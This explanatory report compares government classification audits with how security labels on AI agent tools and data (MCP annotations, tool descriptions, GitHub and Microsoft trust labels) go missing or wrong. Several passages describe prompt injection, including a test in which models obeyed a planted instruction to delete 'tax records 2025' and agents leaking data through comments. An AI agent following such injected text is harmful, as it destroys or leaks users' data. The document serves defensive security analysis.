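Between 1999 and 2006, several agencies searched publicly available records at the National Archives and the presidential libraries for secrets released by mistake, and had at least 25,315 records withdrawn. After the historian Matthew Aid complained, ISOO published its *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006).

ISOO sampled 1,353 of the withdrawn records. It judged that 64% contained information that clearly qualified for classification, 24% were clearly wrong to withdraw and 12% were questionable. The rates varied greatly from one search to another:

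| Search | Records withdrawn | Sample | Clearly wrong | Questionable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 17,702 | 403 | 8% | 18% |
| CIA, State Department intelligence files | 3,147 | 427 | 32% | 18% |
| National Archives, Kennedy Library | 816 | 251 | 0% | 2% |
| CIA, records that a researcher's online collection came from | 254 | 138 | 13% | 9% |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency | 134 | 134 | 100% | 0% |

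The overall 24% gives too much weight to small searches. The Air Force accounted for most of the withdrawals but less than a third of the sample. Weighting each rate by the number of records withdrawn gives

(0.08 × 17,702 + 0.32 × 3,147 + 0.13 × 254 + 134) / 22,053 ≈ 12%

so about one withdrawal in eight was clearly wrong in the searches that ISOO sampled. The emergency agency's 100% is also a procedural finding. It had reclassified records that it had properly released, which the rules then prohibited whatever the records contained.

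In other respects, ISOO's standard was lenient toward the agencies. ISOO counted a withdrawal as appropriate if any information in the record qualified for classification. Many of the CIA's withdrawals passed only because a CIA official's name appeared on a list of people who had received a copy.

Some of the wrong labels were deliberate. The CIA withdrew unclassified records alongside sensitive ones to hide which ones were sensitive. In a message accompanying the audit, ISOO's director, J. William Leonard, objected that this left other officials, and even his own auditors, unable to tell which records were really secret.

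The audit is better evidence of how many false alarms a search for missed secrets can produce than of how well classification works across the government. The reviewers were searching decades-old public records for something to withdraw, whereas most classifiers are labelling new documents. Leonard also wrote that trained classifiers "got it clearly right only 64% of the time", but went too far in treating this as a sign of wider problems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant* (2006) also went too far in calling the audit in effect a snapshot of classification across the government.

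In 2002 a team at the Kennedy Library assessed nearly 200,000 pages and flagged 405 documents that staff might have released without authority. By the time of the audit, other agencies had ruled on 399 of them and found that 319 (80%) were unclassified or fit for full release, while the other 80 contained information that still needed protection. Yet ISOO judged 98% of the library withdrawals it sampled to be appropriate. The 80% and 98% figures are hard to reconcile unless the agencies were willing to release information that they could still have kept secret.

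The Air Force made fewer errors when it was looking for the particular intelligence sources and methods that had prompted its search than when it dealt with other agencies' information. But even correctly withdrawing a record didn't recover copies that researchers had already made, and ISOO warned that removing a record could draw attention to it.

### After an error is found

A wrong label may stay in place even after someone finds it. The CIA's inspectors often couldn't easily edit the documents they reviewed, so they told officers or local specialists about recurring errors to prevent new ones. This leaves the wrong label in the existing document, where the next person can copy it.

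Tracing those copies depends on source lists. Across the government, about 71% of the documents checked in 2016 met the rule on listing sources. If each document in a chain of three independently has a 71% chance of a complete list, the chance that all three lists are complete is 0.71³ ≈ 36%. A complete list identifies only a document's sources, so to find everything derived from a wrong document, someone would have to search later documents for references to it. The published audit results count errors but not how many derived documents anyone relabelled.

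Correcting a guide has a wider effect, because it changes every later decision based on that guide. In a government-wide review reported in ISOO's *2017 Report to the President*, agencies examined 2,865 guides, cancelled 221 and consolidated 533. But people have to receive the new version. In 2005 the Pentagon's central library held an estimated 1,400 guides, while just 17 organisations reported having more than 2,200, according to GAO. The library couldn't force anyone to send updates or report that a guide had been cancelled.

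The appeals panel publishes the documents it releases, and agencies must consider its decisions when they review other records for declassification. One ruling can therefore influence many labels, but only as officials review each record.

In 2016 ISOO began returning to agencies two years after an inspection to see what they had fixed. The first five had dealt with only 46% of its findings and recommendations, with individual agencies ranging from 31% to 67%. In the next year's follow-up reviews, the figure was 39%. In 2016, 48% of agencies also didn't report steps to correct all the weaknesses that their own inspections had found.

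The follow-up reviews in 2016 found errors in just over 60% of 238 recent documents. That year's full inspections found errors in 48%, but they covered different agencies, so the higher rate in the follow-up reviews doesn't show that inspections failed or that marking got worse.

Evidence from declassification is more encouraging. ISOO scores agencies on how well they review old records before release, including whether they spot secrets that belong to another agency. This is one of the few routine checks for labels that are about to become too loose. The average score rose from 79 in fiscal 2008 to 97 in fiscal 2012, while ISOO repeated the checks and published the score. ISOO assessed 22 agencies in 2008 and 16 in 2012, so the rise may partly reflect which agencies it chose.

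ISOO found that agencies with fewer marking errors used marking tools and templates, had quality control and regularly sampled their documents. These practices may reduce errors, or well-run agencies may simply have both good practices and fewer errors.

### Attempts at reform

After the 2006 audit, Leonard asked agencies to routinely sample their current documents and make it easier to challenge classifications. He also suggested appointing impartial officials solely to look for inappropriate classification. Interim rules required agencies to tell the public when they withdrew records, and ISOO's *Quarterly Report of Withdrawals of Previously Declassified Records* listed formal withdrawals.

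In its report for 2017, ISOO called for a government-wide technology strategy and a better way to measure how well the system was working. It wanted agencies to include classification in staff performance reviews, which would give people a reason to get labels right. It also proposed adding a member of the public to the appeals panel, but seven years later the panel still consisted entirely of government representatives.

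The White House began a wider review of the classification rules in June 2022. The discussions continued through 2024 and identified some improvements, but the Information Security Oversight Office reports that they produced no new policies. In August 2025 the office's director, Michael Thomas, told the president that the system had operated "largely unchanged for over seventy years".

Starting in fiscal 2025, ISOO planned to choose which agencies to inspect using data on security incidents, training and past results, and to examine their classification guides during the same inspection. This should find more errors for the same effort, and a reviewer who sees the guide and the documents together is more likely to trace a wrong label to its source. But agencies chosen because they look risky will probably have more errors than average. Unless ISOO also inspects some agencies at random, the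 new selection method alone could explain a higher error rate in its next reports.

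## How often the labels on agent tools are missing or wrong

In 2026, several groups of researchers counted the labels on agent tools, which no office like ISOO inspects. They did this either by requesting lists of tools from servers or by reading source code. Most of the groups studied tool annotations, the optional statements that a host can turn into permissions and labels.

### Four annotations and their defaults

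MCP has four annotations that describe how a tool behaves. Each is set to true or false, and if a server leaves one out, the protocol's default value applies.

| Annotation | Meaning if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | false |
| destructiveHint | The tool's changes may destroy something, not just add to it | true |
| idempotentHint | A client can safely repeat the same call | false |
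| openWorldHint | The tool deals with an open set of outside parties | true |

By default, a tool without annotations counts as one that may destroy data, isn't safe to call twice and interacts with external entities, so a missing annotation should work like a label that is too strict. But the Model Context Protocol blog reports that clients vary in how strictly they follow these defaults. Many programming languages treat a missing value as false, so a client that doesn't apply the defaults could read a missing destructiveHint as "not destructive", and the missing label would then work like one that is too permissive.

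The specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The TypeScript toolkit's documentation, Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, adds that clients should never decide how to use a tool based on an untrusted server's annotations. When the designers first discussed annotations, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked what a client could do with a flag it couldn't trust. The designers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

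According to the blog, most clients assume that a user who installs a server trusts it. The rule then offers little protection, because even a stranger's server counts as trusted once installed.

### Turning annotations into permissions

Microsoft suggests three rules for a host that has no specially written policy for a tool:

- If the tool is read-only and closed-world, allow every call.
- If it is read-only and open-world, allow a call only when all its arguments are public.
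- If it is destructive, ask the user.

The second rule exists because reading can also leak data. A web search sends its query to an outside company, so an agent could leak a secret by searching for it. The first rule skips the label check, so a tool that a developer wrongly annotates as read-only and closed-world will run even when the context is untrusted and private.

The three rules don't cover a tool that only adds things. MCP contrasts destructive changes with additive ones, so a developer could reasonably annotate a tool that posts comments as non-destructive. But in Microsoft's version of the GitHub attack, the agent leaked private data by posting a comment. Such a tool needs its own policy even if all its annotations are accurate.

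Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, uses a similar rule. It asks the user before calling a tool unless the tool's annotations mark it as non-destructive and as either read-only or closed-world.

### Missing annotations

The largest count comes from *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026). On 27 July 2026, they took a snapshot of the official MCP registry, a public list of servers, and asked all 9,234 servers with a remote address for their tools. Of these, 4,838 servers returned a total of 98,291 tools, and 26.0% of the tools had no annotations.

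A single publisher lowers that figure considerably. It runs 1,274 of the servers and supplies 44,227 of the tools (45%), all with all four annotations. The tools without annotations therefore all belong to other publishers, and their share of the remaining tools is

(0.26 × 98,291) / (98,291 − 44,227) ≈ 47%

Trofimov and Novikov give the exact share as 47.2%, which is a better guide to what other developers do than the 26.0% for the registry's remote tools as a whole.

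*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) found no annotations on 58.8% of the tools it examined. Afsar drew 400 servers at random from 7,258 packages that people install on their own computers. He tried to start each one once, without repairing it or supplying a password, and the 195 that started offered 2,766 tools. On an earlier list of 24 well-known servers that he had chosen by hand, 41.5% of the tools had no annotations. He attributes the difference to the many reference servers on that list, which usually have annotations.

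Tools on popular servers don't always have annotations, though. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examines 100 servers from GitHub search results ranked by stars, which users give to projects they like. Only 325 of the servers' 1,856 tools had annotations.

| Sample | Tools | No annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Trofimov and Novikov, remote servers | 98,291 | 26.0% |
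| The same, without the largest publisher | 54,064 | 47.2% |
| Afsar, hand-picked servers | about 200 | 41.5% |
| Afsar, random draw of installable servers | 2,766 | 58.8% |
| Shi, Fu and colleagues, popular GitHub servers | 1,856 | 82.5% |

The samples cover different kinds of servers, which probably explains part of the spread. Chance may explain some of it too, because tools on the same server tend to be alike in whether they have annotations. Of the 194 servers in Afsar's draw that offered any tools, 72 had annotations on every tool and 122 on none. His 58.8% therefore reflects 194 separate choices, even though it covers 2,766 tools. The largest server had 300 tools, so the opposite choice by its developer would have moved the rate by about 11 percentage points. Only 16 of the hand-picked servers started, so the 17-point gap between his two samples is weak evidence that careful selection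 makes much difference.

None of these figures accounts for how often people use each tool, so they don't show how many of an agent's calls go to tools without annotations. But missing annotations would affect most agents that combine several servers. If a user picks three servers at random, and each has Afsar's 37% chance of being fully annotated, all three will be fully annotated only about 5% of the time (0.37³).

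Companies that list tools for their assistants have started to require annotations. Anthropic's help page *What is MCP?* lists missing annotations as the most common problem with submissions to its directory, accounting for 30% of rejections. That figure covers only rejected submissions, so it doesn't show how many of all submissions lack annotations. OpenAI lists both missing and incorrect annotations among its common reasons for rejection. In the OpenAI developer forum post *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a developer quotes a rejection notice stating that a tool's annotations didn't appear to match its behaviour. The developer was asked to provide an explicit true or false for every annotation and a justification based on what the tool does.

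### Destructive tools marked as safe

Wrong annotations are harder to count than missing ones because someone has to work out what each tool does. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for 1,000 code repositories sampled from the registry. A program first flagged tools that looked destructive, for example because the name contained "delete" or "send". The researchers then had language models examine 366 of these and classified 269 as destructive, meaning that a call could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

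Yao and colleagues don't state how many of the 269 had annotations marking them as safe, but the share follows from one of their calculations. They paired each tool with each of 41 hosts and asked what would happen if every host sought approval before a call unless the annotations marked the tool as read-only or non-destructive. A destructive tool would then run without approval only if

1. its annotations mark it as read-only or non-destructive, and
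2. its server doesn't ask the user either.

This would happen in 5.4% of the pairs. All the hosts would follow the same rule, so the choice of host makes no difference, and about 5.4% of the flagged destructive tools must meet both conditions. The share marked as safe may be slightly higher, because the calculation leaves out tools from the very few servers that ask the user.

The flagged tools aren't typical, however, because the program automatically flagged most tools that had a destructive annotation, so correct labels are overrepresented among them. In 40 repositories where the researchers listed every tool, the program also missed most of the destructive ones, flagging only 54 of 319. Adding the missed tools raises the 5.4% to at least 10.6%.

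That figure is a minimum because the program never found 131 of the 319 tools at all, and the calculation assumes that tools like these have no annotations and would therefore trigger a prompt. A rough estimate shows how much this could matter. Of the 319 tools, 17% were flagged, 42% were found but not flagged, and 41% were never found. If *s* is the share marked as safe among those found but not flagged, then

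0.17 × 5.4% + 0.42 × s = 10.6%, which gives s ≈ 23%

If the tools the program never found were also marked as safe 23% of the time, the overall rate would be 0.17 × 5.4% + 0.83 × 23% ≈ 20%. This estimate uses raw counts and ignores the weights Yao and colleagues gave to different repositories, so it gives only the rough size of the possible error.

Some of the "wrong" annotations may be right. Yao and colleagues count sending a message as destructive, but MCP contrasts destructive changes with additive ones, and a developer could fairly call sending a message additive. The language models also classified some reversible actions, such as renaming a project, as destructive. Based on a check by two people, the researchers estimate that removing reversible or harmless actions would cut the number of tools counted as destructive by about 12%. Developers would be especially likely to mark these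 tools as non-destructive, so these tools could account for much of the 5.4%.

Harmless tools that a host would treat as dangerous are much more common. About 82% of the tools that the program flagged but the researchers judged not to be destructive would trigger a prompt under the same hypothetical rule, nearly always because no annotation marks them as safe. The rate is probably lower for ordinary tools, since the program selected ones that looked dangerous.

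Trofimov and Novikov found that developers explicitly marked only 3.1% of tools as destructive, while 21% of the tools in the 40 fully listed repositories were destructive. These figures come from different samples, so the gap between them is approximate. Yao and colleagues also estimate that 70% of destructive tools (95% confidence interval 43% to 88%) have neither a destructive annotation nor any confirmation step on the server. Hosts that follow MCP's defaults would treat most of these tools as destructive anyway.

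The 5.4% and 10.6% figures both concern whether a tool changes or destroys things. Neither study checked how often closed-world annotations are wrong, so that error rate is still unmeasured. The support team's host relied on a closed-world annotation when it marked customer tickets as trusted.

### Descriptions that don't match the code

Developers who write a policy for someone else's tool may also rely on its description, a short text that the agent's language model reads when it chooses a tool. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared tools' descriptions with their code in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*. They counted a mismatch if a tool's function differed from its description or if running the tool had an undisclosed effect.

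Their program found mismatches in 1,907 of 17,030 tools (11.2%). The researchers checked 400 of its results by hand and disagreed with 13. Of the 2,214 servers, all written in Python, 775 (35%) had at least one mismatched tool. Another 2,170 tools had no description. Shi, Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers don't realise that the Python toolkit copies the description from a comment in the code, so a tool without the comment gets no description.

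Only some mismatches would make a security label too permissive. In the most common kind, 35.4% of the total, the description overstated what the tool could do. If a tool is described as searching both local and cloud files but searches only local ones, a label based on that description may be too strict. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8% of the mismatches, or about 2.8% of all the tools checked. These are more dangerous, though some only use disk space or computing time. The 24.8% leaves out some side effects because each tool is counted only under its main type of mismatch.

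Three of the real tools show how a wrong description could affect a label:

- One tool claims to convert a local PDF file to text, but its code uploads the file to an outside service. Someone relying on the description could annotate it as read-only and closed-world. Under Microsoft's rules, the agent could then send a private contract to the service without any check. If the tool were marked as open-world, the agent could convert only public files.
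- A tool that claims to repeat a message also returns a secret key from the server's settings. If a host works out the result's label from the message alone, it will label the key public, and the agent may post it anywhere.
- A third tool places orders on a cryptocurrency exchange. Its description promises that the user must approve each order, but the code submits the order immediately. A developer who believed the promise might turn off the host's own prompt to avoid asking twice.

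Shi, Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the code with the tools' annotations, so their rate can't be added to Yao and colleagues' rate. A tool may have an inaccurate description and accurate annotations, or the reverse.

### The same mistake on many tools

Mismatches are concentrated on relatively few servers. The table works out the full distribution from the totals that Shi, Zhang and colleagues report.

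| Mismatched tools found on a server | Servers | Mismatched tools in the group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,439 | 0 |
| 1 | 427 | 427 |
| 2 | 165 | 330 |
| 3 or more | 183 | 1,150 |

The 183 servers in the last row are 8.27% of all servers but hold 60.3% of the mismatched tools. 1,480 of the mismatched tools (78%) share a server with at least one other, so a user who finds one wrong description has good reason to doubt the server's other descriptions.

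If mismatches occurred independently across tools, they would affect more servers. The average server had about eight tools with descriptions. If every server had eight, and each tool had an 11.2% chance of a mismatch, about 61% of servers would have at least one (1 − 0.888⁸), compared with the 35% observed. Some of the difference is because servers vary in size. The ranking is also by number of mismatches rather than by rate, so some of the 183 servers may just have many tools.

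Mismatches on the same server also tend to be of the same type. On servers with more than one mismatch, 66% of the mismatched tools had their server's most common type. This figure is high partly because, when a server has only two mismatches, the most common type always accounts for at least one of them. Shi, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the pattern arises because developers reuse code templates and writing habits for several tools. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

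Annotations show more directly how far a template can spread. The most common combination in Trofimov and Novikov's census marks a tool as read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world, and appears on 39.9% of tools. Excluding the largest publisher's 44,227 tools lowers the share to 7.3%, so about 35,000 of those tools must have the same four values. These values may well be right, for instance if all the tools look things up on the web. But if the template were wrong, one mistake would affect more tools than most audits could examine, much as an error in a government classification guide can affect many documents.

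Other publishers also reuse the same annotations across their tools, though less. Among servers with any annotations, a server's most common combination of annotations typically covers 79.4% of its tools. Trofimov and Novikov therefore warn that the presence of an annotation is weak evidence that anyone chose it for that tool.

### Correct annotations that change nothing

A correct annotation protects the user only if the host acts on it. Yao and colleagues traced what 41 open-source hosts do by default before an ordinary tool call. The hosts were 25 applications, such as coding assistants and chat programs, and 16 toolkits for building agents.

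| Default before an ordinary call | Hosts | Effect of a destructive annotation |
|---|---|---|
| The host asks the user | 7 | None, because the host asks anyway |
| No approval step | 32 | None, because the host ignores it |
| Annotations decide | 1 (Codex CLI) | The host asks the user |
| A language model decides | 1 (Qwen Code) | Not counted |

Annotating a tool as destructive therefore made no difference on 39 of the 41 hosts. The 32 hosts without an approval step include all 16 toolkits, although 12 of the toolkits let developers add their own check. Microsoft's Agent Framework is one of these 12, and its approval option is off by default.

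Wrong read-only annotations can still do harm on a host that ignores destructive annotations. The code editor VS Code normally asks for confirmation before each tool call, whether or not the tool is marked as destructive, but it doesn't ask if the tool is marked as read-only. A tool wrongly marked as read-only therefore runs without confirmation.

Yao and colleagues confirmed the pattern with a small test server. Its tool for deleting notes was correctly annotated as destructive but had no other protection. A user asked an agent to list the notes and delete one called "old draft", but the list also contained a planted instruction to delete "tax records 2025". The researchers ran this test with five inexpensive language models on four of the toolkits. One model never attempted to delete the tax records. The other four attempted it 180 times in total, and every attempt succeeded.

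The results may not carry over to commercial products. Yao and colleagues had to rely on documentation for seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor. Adding these applications lowered the share of tool–application pairs without approval from 60.7% to 47.5%, about what would happen if all seven always required approval. The MCP blog also describes confirmation prompts as the most common use of annotations today, so some hosts outside the sample may make more use of annotations.

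Most hosts currently ignore destructive annotations, so a tool works the same whether its annotation is right or wrong. Developers therefore have little chance to notice a wrong annotation, and they gain little by marking a dangerous tool as safe. If more hosts start to skip prompts for tools marked as safe, developers will have more to gain from false labels, and the share of destructive tools marked as safe could rise above what Yao and colleagues found.

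## How data gets its labels, and where the rules misfire

One tool can return a stranger's comment on one call and a colleague's file on the next, so both the tool and the data it returns need labels. People can't read every item before the agent uses it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in everyday use as of April 2026. None let users label data, although eight research papers had proposed ways to do it. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between trust labels and the way users think, but a count of products can't establish the reason.

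Software therefore usually labels data by a rule about its source, such as which repository holds a file, who can open it, whether its location is on a list, or how its author marked it. These rules replace a hard question, such as who really wrote the text, with an easier one about where it is.

### Private repositories

According to Microsoft, GitHub's MCP server labels files and issues from private repositories as trusted. The documentation for the code that assigns the labels, pkg.go.dev's *Package ifc*, gives more detailed rules:

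| Data | Integrity label | Confidentiality label |
|---|---|---|
| Files and commits | trusted in private repositories, untrusted in public ones | same as the repository |
| Issues | always untrusted | same as the repository |
| Releases | trusted | private if the repository is private or the result includes an unpublished draft |
| Logs of automated builds and tests | untrusted | same as the repository |
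| List of collaborators | trusted | always private |
| Security alerts | untrusted | always private |

The rule for issues contradicts Microsoft's account, because an agent that works only on private repositories still loses its trusted context as soon as it reads an issue. pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026) documents the version that GitHub published on 18 May 2026, which already included this rule.

Files in a private repository count as trusted because only collaborators can add them. But a collaborator can add text that someone else wrote. Suppose a developer copies an open-source library, including its README, into a private repository. GitHub's server labels the README untrusted in the library's public repository but trusted in the private one, though the text is the same. If the README contains an instruction aimed at agents, that instruction becomes trusted without anyone deciding to trust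 it. The same happens when a developer pastes a customer's bug report into a file in a private repository.

The rule for issues errs in the other direction. In a private repository where only employees write issues, it gives every issue an integrity label that is too strict. The errors from such a rule cluster by repository, since it can label everything correctly in one and mislabel every issue in another.

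GitHub treats logs as untrusted, even in a private repository, because they can repeat text from an outsider's pull request or a downloaded package. It treats releases as trusted because only people with write access can publish them, but release notes can quote the titles of outsiders' pull requests.

GitHub has another product, Agentic Workflows, in which agents do repository chores such as sorting new issues. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes its five trust levels, which depend on who wrote an item and whether a maintainer has endorsed it. The developer sets a minimum level, and software removes everything below it before the agent sees the results. The two products treat some of the same items very differently:

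| Item | GitHub's MCP server | Agentic Workflows |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider's code that a maintainer merged into a public repository | untrusted | "merged", the highest level |
| Maintainer's issue in a public repository | untrusted | "approved", the second highest |
| Any issue in a private repository | untrusted | at least "approved" |
| Newcomer's issue in a public repository | untrusted | "none", the second lowest |

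The products differ most in how they label merged code. The MCP server bases the label on who could have written the code, while Agentic Workflows treats the merge as an endorsement. Which label is right depends on how the maintainer read the code. Someone who checks that a change works may overlook a comment addressed to an agent.

Maintainers can also endorse an item by tagging it or, in an optional mode, by reacting to it with an emoji. GitHub lists thumbs-up and heart as the default reactions. People already use a thumbs-up to agree with a comment, so a maintainer could endorse text for agents without meaning to. GitHub Next acknowledges that if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, comments from that account still count as approved.

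By default, Agentic Workflows sets the minimum level at "approved" for public repositories and applies no filter to private ones. Filtering private repositories at that level wouldn't stop a customer's text in a private issue, because everything in a private repository counts as approved. If an item's level is too low, the agent never sees it, even if it is a newcomer's useful bug report. The log records each removed item's author and the reason for its removal, so a maintainer can look for such mistakes, but it has no such entry for text that wrongly gets through.

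### Access lists

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, which stops a personal assistant from giving private records to the wrong people. FlowSeal can take a record's owner and permitted readers from email senders, document access lists and contacts. Shim and colleagues point out that email and document systems already hold this information, so nobody has to create it for the agent.

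A confidentiality label should record who is meant to open a file, so it will be wrong if it is based on an access list that lets other people in. If someone in personnel accidentally shares a salary spreadsheet with the whole company, a label based on the access list allows an agent to send the figures to any employee. The mistake may have done little harm while nobody knew the file existed, but an agent searching for an answer to a routine question could find it.

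The sender of an email is an even less reliable guide to whose information it contains. In one test scenario, Jane's assistant knows Mark's mental health diagnosis, and his ex-wife Emily tries to extract it. If Mark's doctor had emailed Jane the diagnosis, the sender field would name the doctor, although the information is about Mark.

FlowSeal can miss a secret that nobody has registered. It recognises sensitive data by comparing what the assistant reads with a store of registered records. If a record isn't in the store, reading it doesn't restrict the assistant, and the language model that checks outgoing messages doesn't receive the record for comparison.

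Access also changes over time. GitHub's server therefore labels data "private" and leaves the client to look up the repository's readers when data is about to leave. This way, the client doesn't rely on an old membership list like the one that let Marco receive the sales figures. Secret gists are pieces of text that anyone with the web address can open. GitHub labels them private too, but the client can't look up their readers because nobody can list everyone who has the address.

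### Declared lists and what they leave out

An operator can also write a policy that determines the labels. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) runs the agent in a virtual machine and checks its file changes and network requests at the machine's boundary. The operator's policy lists trusted sources, sensitive data and the highest sensitivity level each destination may receive. The system treats anything unlisted as untrusted and public.

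That default is safe for integrity and unsafe for confidentiality. If the operator forgets to list a trusted source, Kairos holds back actions that depend on it until a reviewer decides. The reviewer can be a person but is normally a separate language model. If the operator forgets to list a secret, Kairos treats it as public and may release it. Other defaults fail in other ways:

| Default for unlisted data | A stranger's text | A secret | Harmless data from a colleague |
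|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted and public (Agent Framework at launch) | can steer the agent | may leave | causes no interruption |
| Untrusted and public (Kairos) | can't steer an action without review | may leave | may cause a review |
| Untrusted and readable only by the user (FlowSh's example) | can't steer a protected action | can't leave freely | may block an action or cause a prompt |
| Unknown (*APPA*) | resolved or refused when a check needs the label | resolved or refused | resolved or refused |

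Kairos releases a secret that nobody declared sensitive without review only if the destination comes from a trusted source, such as the user's request, and is also in the policy. Otherwise the request goes to the reviewer. Suppose the policy lists the company's public website as a destination for public data, and the user asks the agent to publish a project folder there. If the folder contains a customer list that nobody declared sensitive, the list goes online without review.

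A declared location also protects data only while the data stays there. Hempel and colleagues acknowledge that if the agent moves a sensitive file to another path before reading it, the sensitivity label doesn't follow.

On AgentDojo, Kairos reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks when there was no attack. When the researchers removed the reviewer and refused everything the policy couldn't approve, task completion fell to 42.7%, with no measurable gain in security. The strict integrity default, which treats all unlisted data as untrusted, was therefore practical only because the reviewer, a second model, could allow exceptions. The researchers ran each configuration once and wrote the policies themselves, so the results don't show how often an operator would leave something out of a policy.

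*APPA* postpones the decision. Suppose Dana's agent reads an export from a company wiki that has no label, and then tries to email part of it to a client:

1. The software adds the wiki to a set of unresolved sources and leaves the rest of the context label unchanged.
2. The agent carries on with work that doesn't depend on the missing label.
3. The email does depend on it, so the software runs a "cast", a routine that determines the label, for example by requesting the wiki's access list.
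4. If the cast returns {Dana, Eli}, the client isn't a permitted reader and the check fails. If there is no suitable cast, or the cast itself fails, the software refuses the email.

Each cast has a ceiling, the most permissive label it may assign. If the ceiling for the wiki is "employees only", a faulty cast can't make a page public, but it can still wrongly open a page to every employee. *APPA* proves that postponing labels never allows more than labelling everything in advance would, assuming each cast assigns a label at least as strict as the correct one. A cast that copies an overly broad access list breaks that assumption.

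A failed lookup can also produce a permissive label. The GitHub developer gokhanarkan (2026), in *Add ifc label for get_file_contents tool*, proposed code that checked whether a repository was private before labelling a file. The first version gave the file the label for public repositories if the lookup failed. After a review, the developer changed the code to omit the label in that case, and described labels as "best-effort metadata, not security gating yet".

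If tool output has no label, the client determines how to treat it. Both defaults that Microsoft has published for Agent Framework treat unlabelled tool output as public. A client with that default would still treat a private file as public after a failed lookup, whereas *APPA* would keep the file's label unknown.

### Sensitivity labels on company documents

Companies often mark documents with sensitivity labels such as "Confidential", and an agent's software can reuse those labels. An employee who chooses a label does much the same job as a government official marking a document. But officials work under formal rules and inspections, so the error rates from government audits may not apply to an ordinary office.

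Even a correct sensitivity label covers only confidentiality. A confidential contract may contain paragraphs that the other company wrote, so the label is no reason to trust the contract's text.

A correct label also does nothing if the software ignores it. In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat used emails that carried confidential labels, despite company policies meant to prevent this. Customers reported the problem on 21 January, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Microsoft blamed a code error that let Copilot pick up messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* notes that these folders presumably contain whole threads, including incoming messages, and reports that Microsoft has deployed a fix. Because the labels were correct,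 checking them would not have revealed the fault.

Copilot may also use a labelled document without any fault in the code. Briefly's *Copilot Chat bug bypasses DLP on 'Confidential' email* quotes Microsoft documentation on a setting that keeps labelled content from Copilot in certain Office applications but leaves it available to Copilot in Teams and Copilot Chat. An employee who sees a confidential document in an answer therefore can't tell whether someone chose the wrong label, the software failed to enforce it, or the setting never covered that application.

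### One label or many

The coarsest scheme gives each tool fixed labels. Ntousakis (2026), in *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, proposes SAMOS, in which a developer or administrator marks each tool by hand as high or low confidentiality, once for what it reads and once for what it writes. But GitHub's file-reading tool works on both public and private repositories, so a high label is too strict for public files and a low label is too permissive for private ones. Ntousakis suggests returning the label with each result or splitting the tool in two. Splitting the tool works only if the agent's planning model chooses the right one.

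GitHub's server gives each result one label, the join of its contents' labels. Suppose a search returns 30 issues, each with an independent 5% chance of coming from a private repository. The whole result will be labeled private with probability 1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%, even though most of the issues are public. GitHub justifies the single label in its documentation on the grounds that the agent can copy any of the issues together once they are in its context. This reasoning holds if the model reads the whole result, but a system that can hide parts of a result in variables, as FIDES does, could use separate labels.

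The code that combines labels can also be wrong. The first version of the search rule in *Add ifc label for search_issues tool* (gokhanarkan, 2026) labelled the whole result public if any matching repository was public. With one public issue and 29 private ones, it would have labelled all 30 public. The automated tests checked for this result, so they passed. GitHub's AI reviewer raised three other problems, and a human colleague then pointed out that a reader must have access to every private repository in the result. The developer reversed the rule before merging it into the main code on 13 May 2026.

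The specification for a related repository search tool contained a similar error. It treated all results as public because the user could already see the repositories. But a private repository that the user can see isn't open to everyone, and the developer changed that rule too.

GitHub still labels an empty search result public because it contains no repository data. But if an agent searches a company's private issues for "merger" and finds nothing, the empty result reveals that none of the issues it searched mentions one.

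Microsoft's label format also allows labels on individual fields. A field without its own label takes the label of the object that contains it. If a developer marks a support ticket as trusted and only its body as untrusted, a customer comments field added later will be trusted until someone notices. It is safer to mark the ticket as untrusted and mark as trusted only the fields that the company's own software writes, such as the ticket number.

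Finer labels take more work and create more chances for error. To add a server to Microsoft's experimental gateway, a developer has to describe the structure of each tool's output, write a function that labels it, and choose or write a policy. Suppose a server has 40 tools and each labelling rule has a 1% chance of being wrong. One rule per tool would give an expected 0.4 wrong rules, while a rule for each of five fields per tool would give 2. The finer rules would need an error rate below 0.2% to produce fewer wrong rules than the coarser ones.

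Labeling each field separately might well make wrong labels less common, because it is easier to work out who writes a ticket's status field than who wrote everything in the ticket. A wrong field label also affects less data than a wrong label on the whole result. But measuring either effect would require error rates for source labels, which Microsoft, GitHub and the papers on Kairos, *APPA*, SAMOS and FlowSeal don't report. The mistakes in GitHub's draft code show how such errors arise, but not how many remain in the rules agents use now.

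## How labels on agent tools can be audited

An auditor can check a tool's labels before anyone lists the tool, after each update, or after something goes wrong. Each check relies on different evidence, so it misses different errors.

| Method | Evidence | Errors it can reveal | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | Source code, next to the description or annotations | Actions that the declaration omits or denies | Anything in code the auditor can't get, such as a remote service |
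| Running the tool in a sandbox | Answers, file access and network traffic during test calls | Undeclared behaviour during those calls | Behaviour that the test calls don't trigger |
| Registry vetting | The developer's submission, sometimes with the code | Missing labels and obvious contradictions | Changes after approval |
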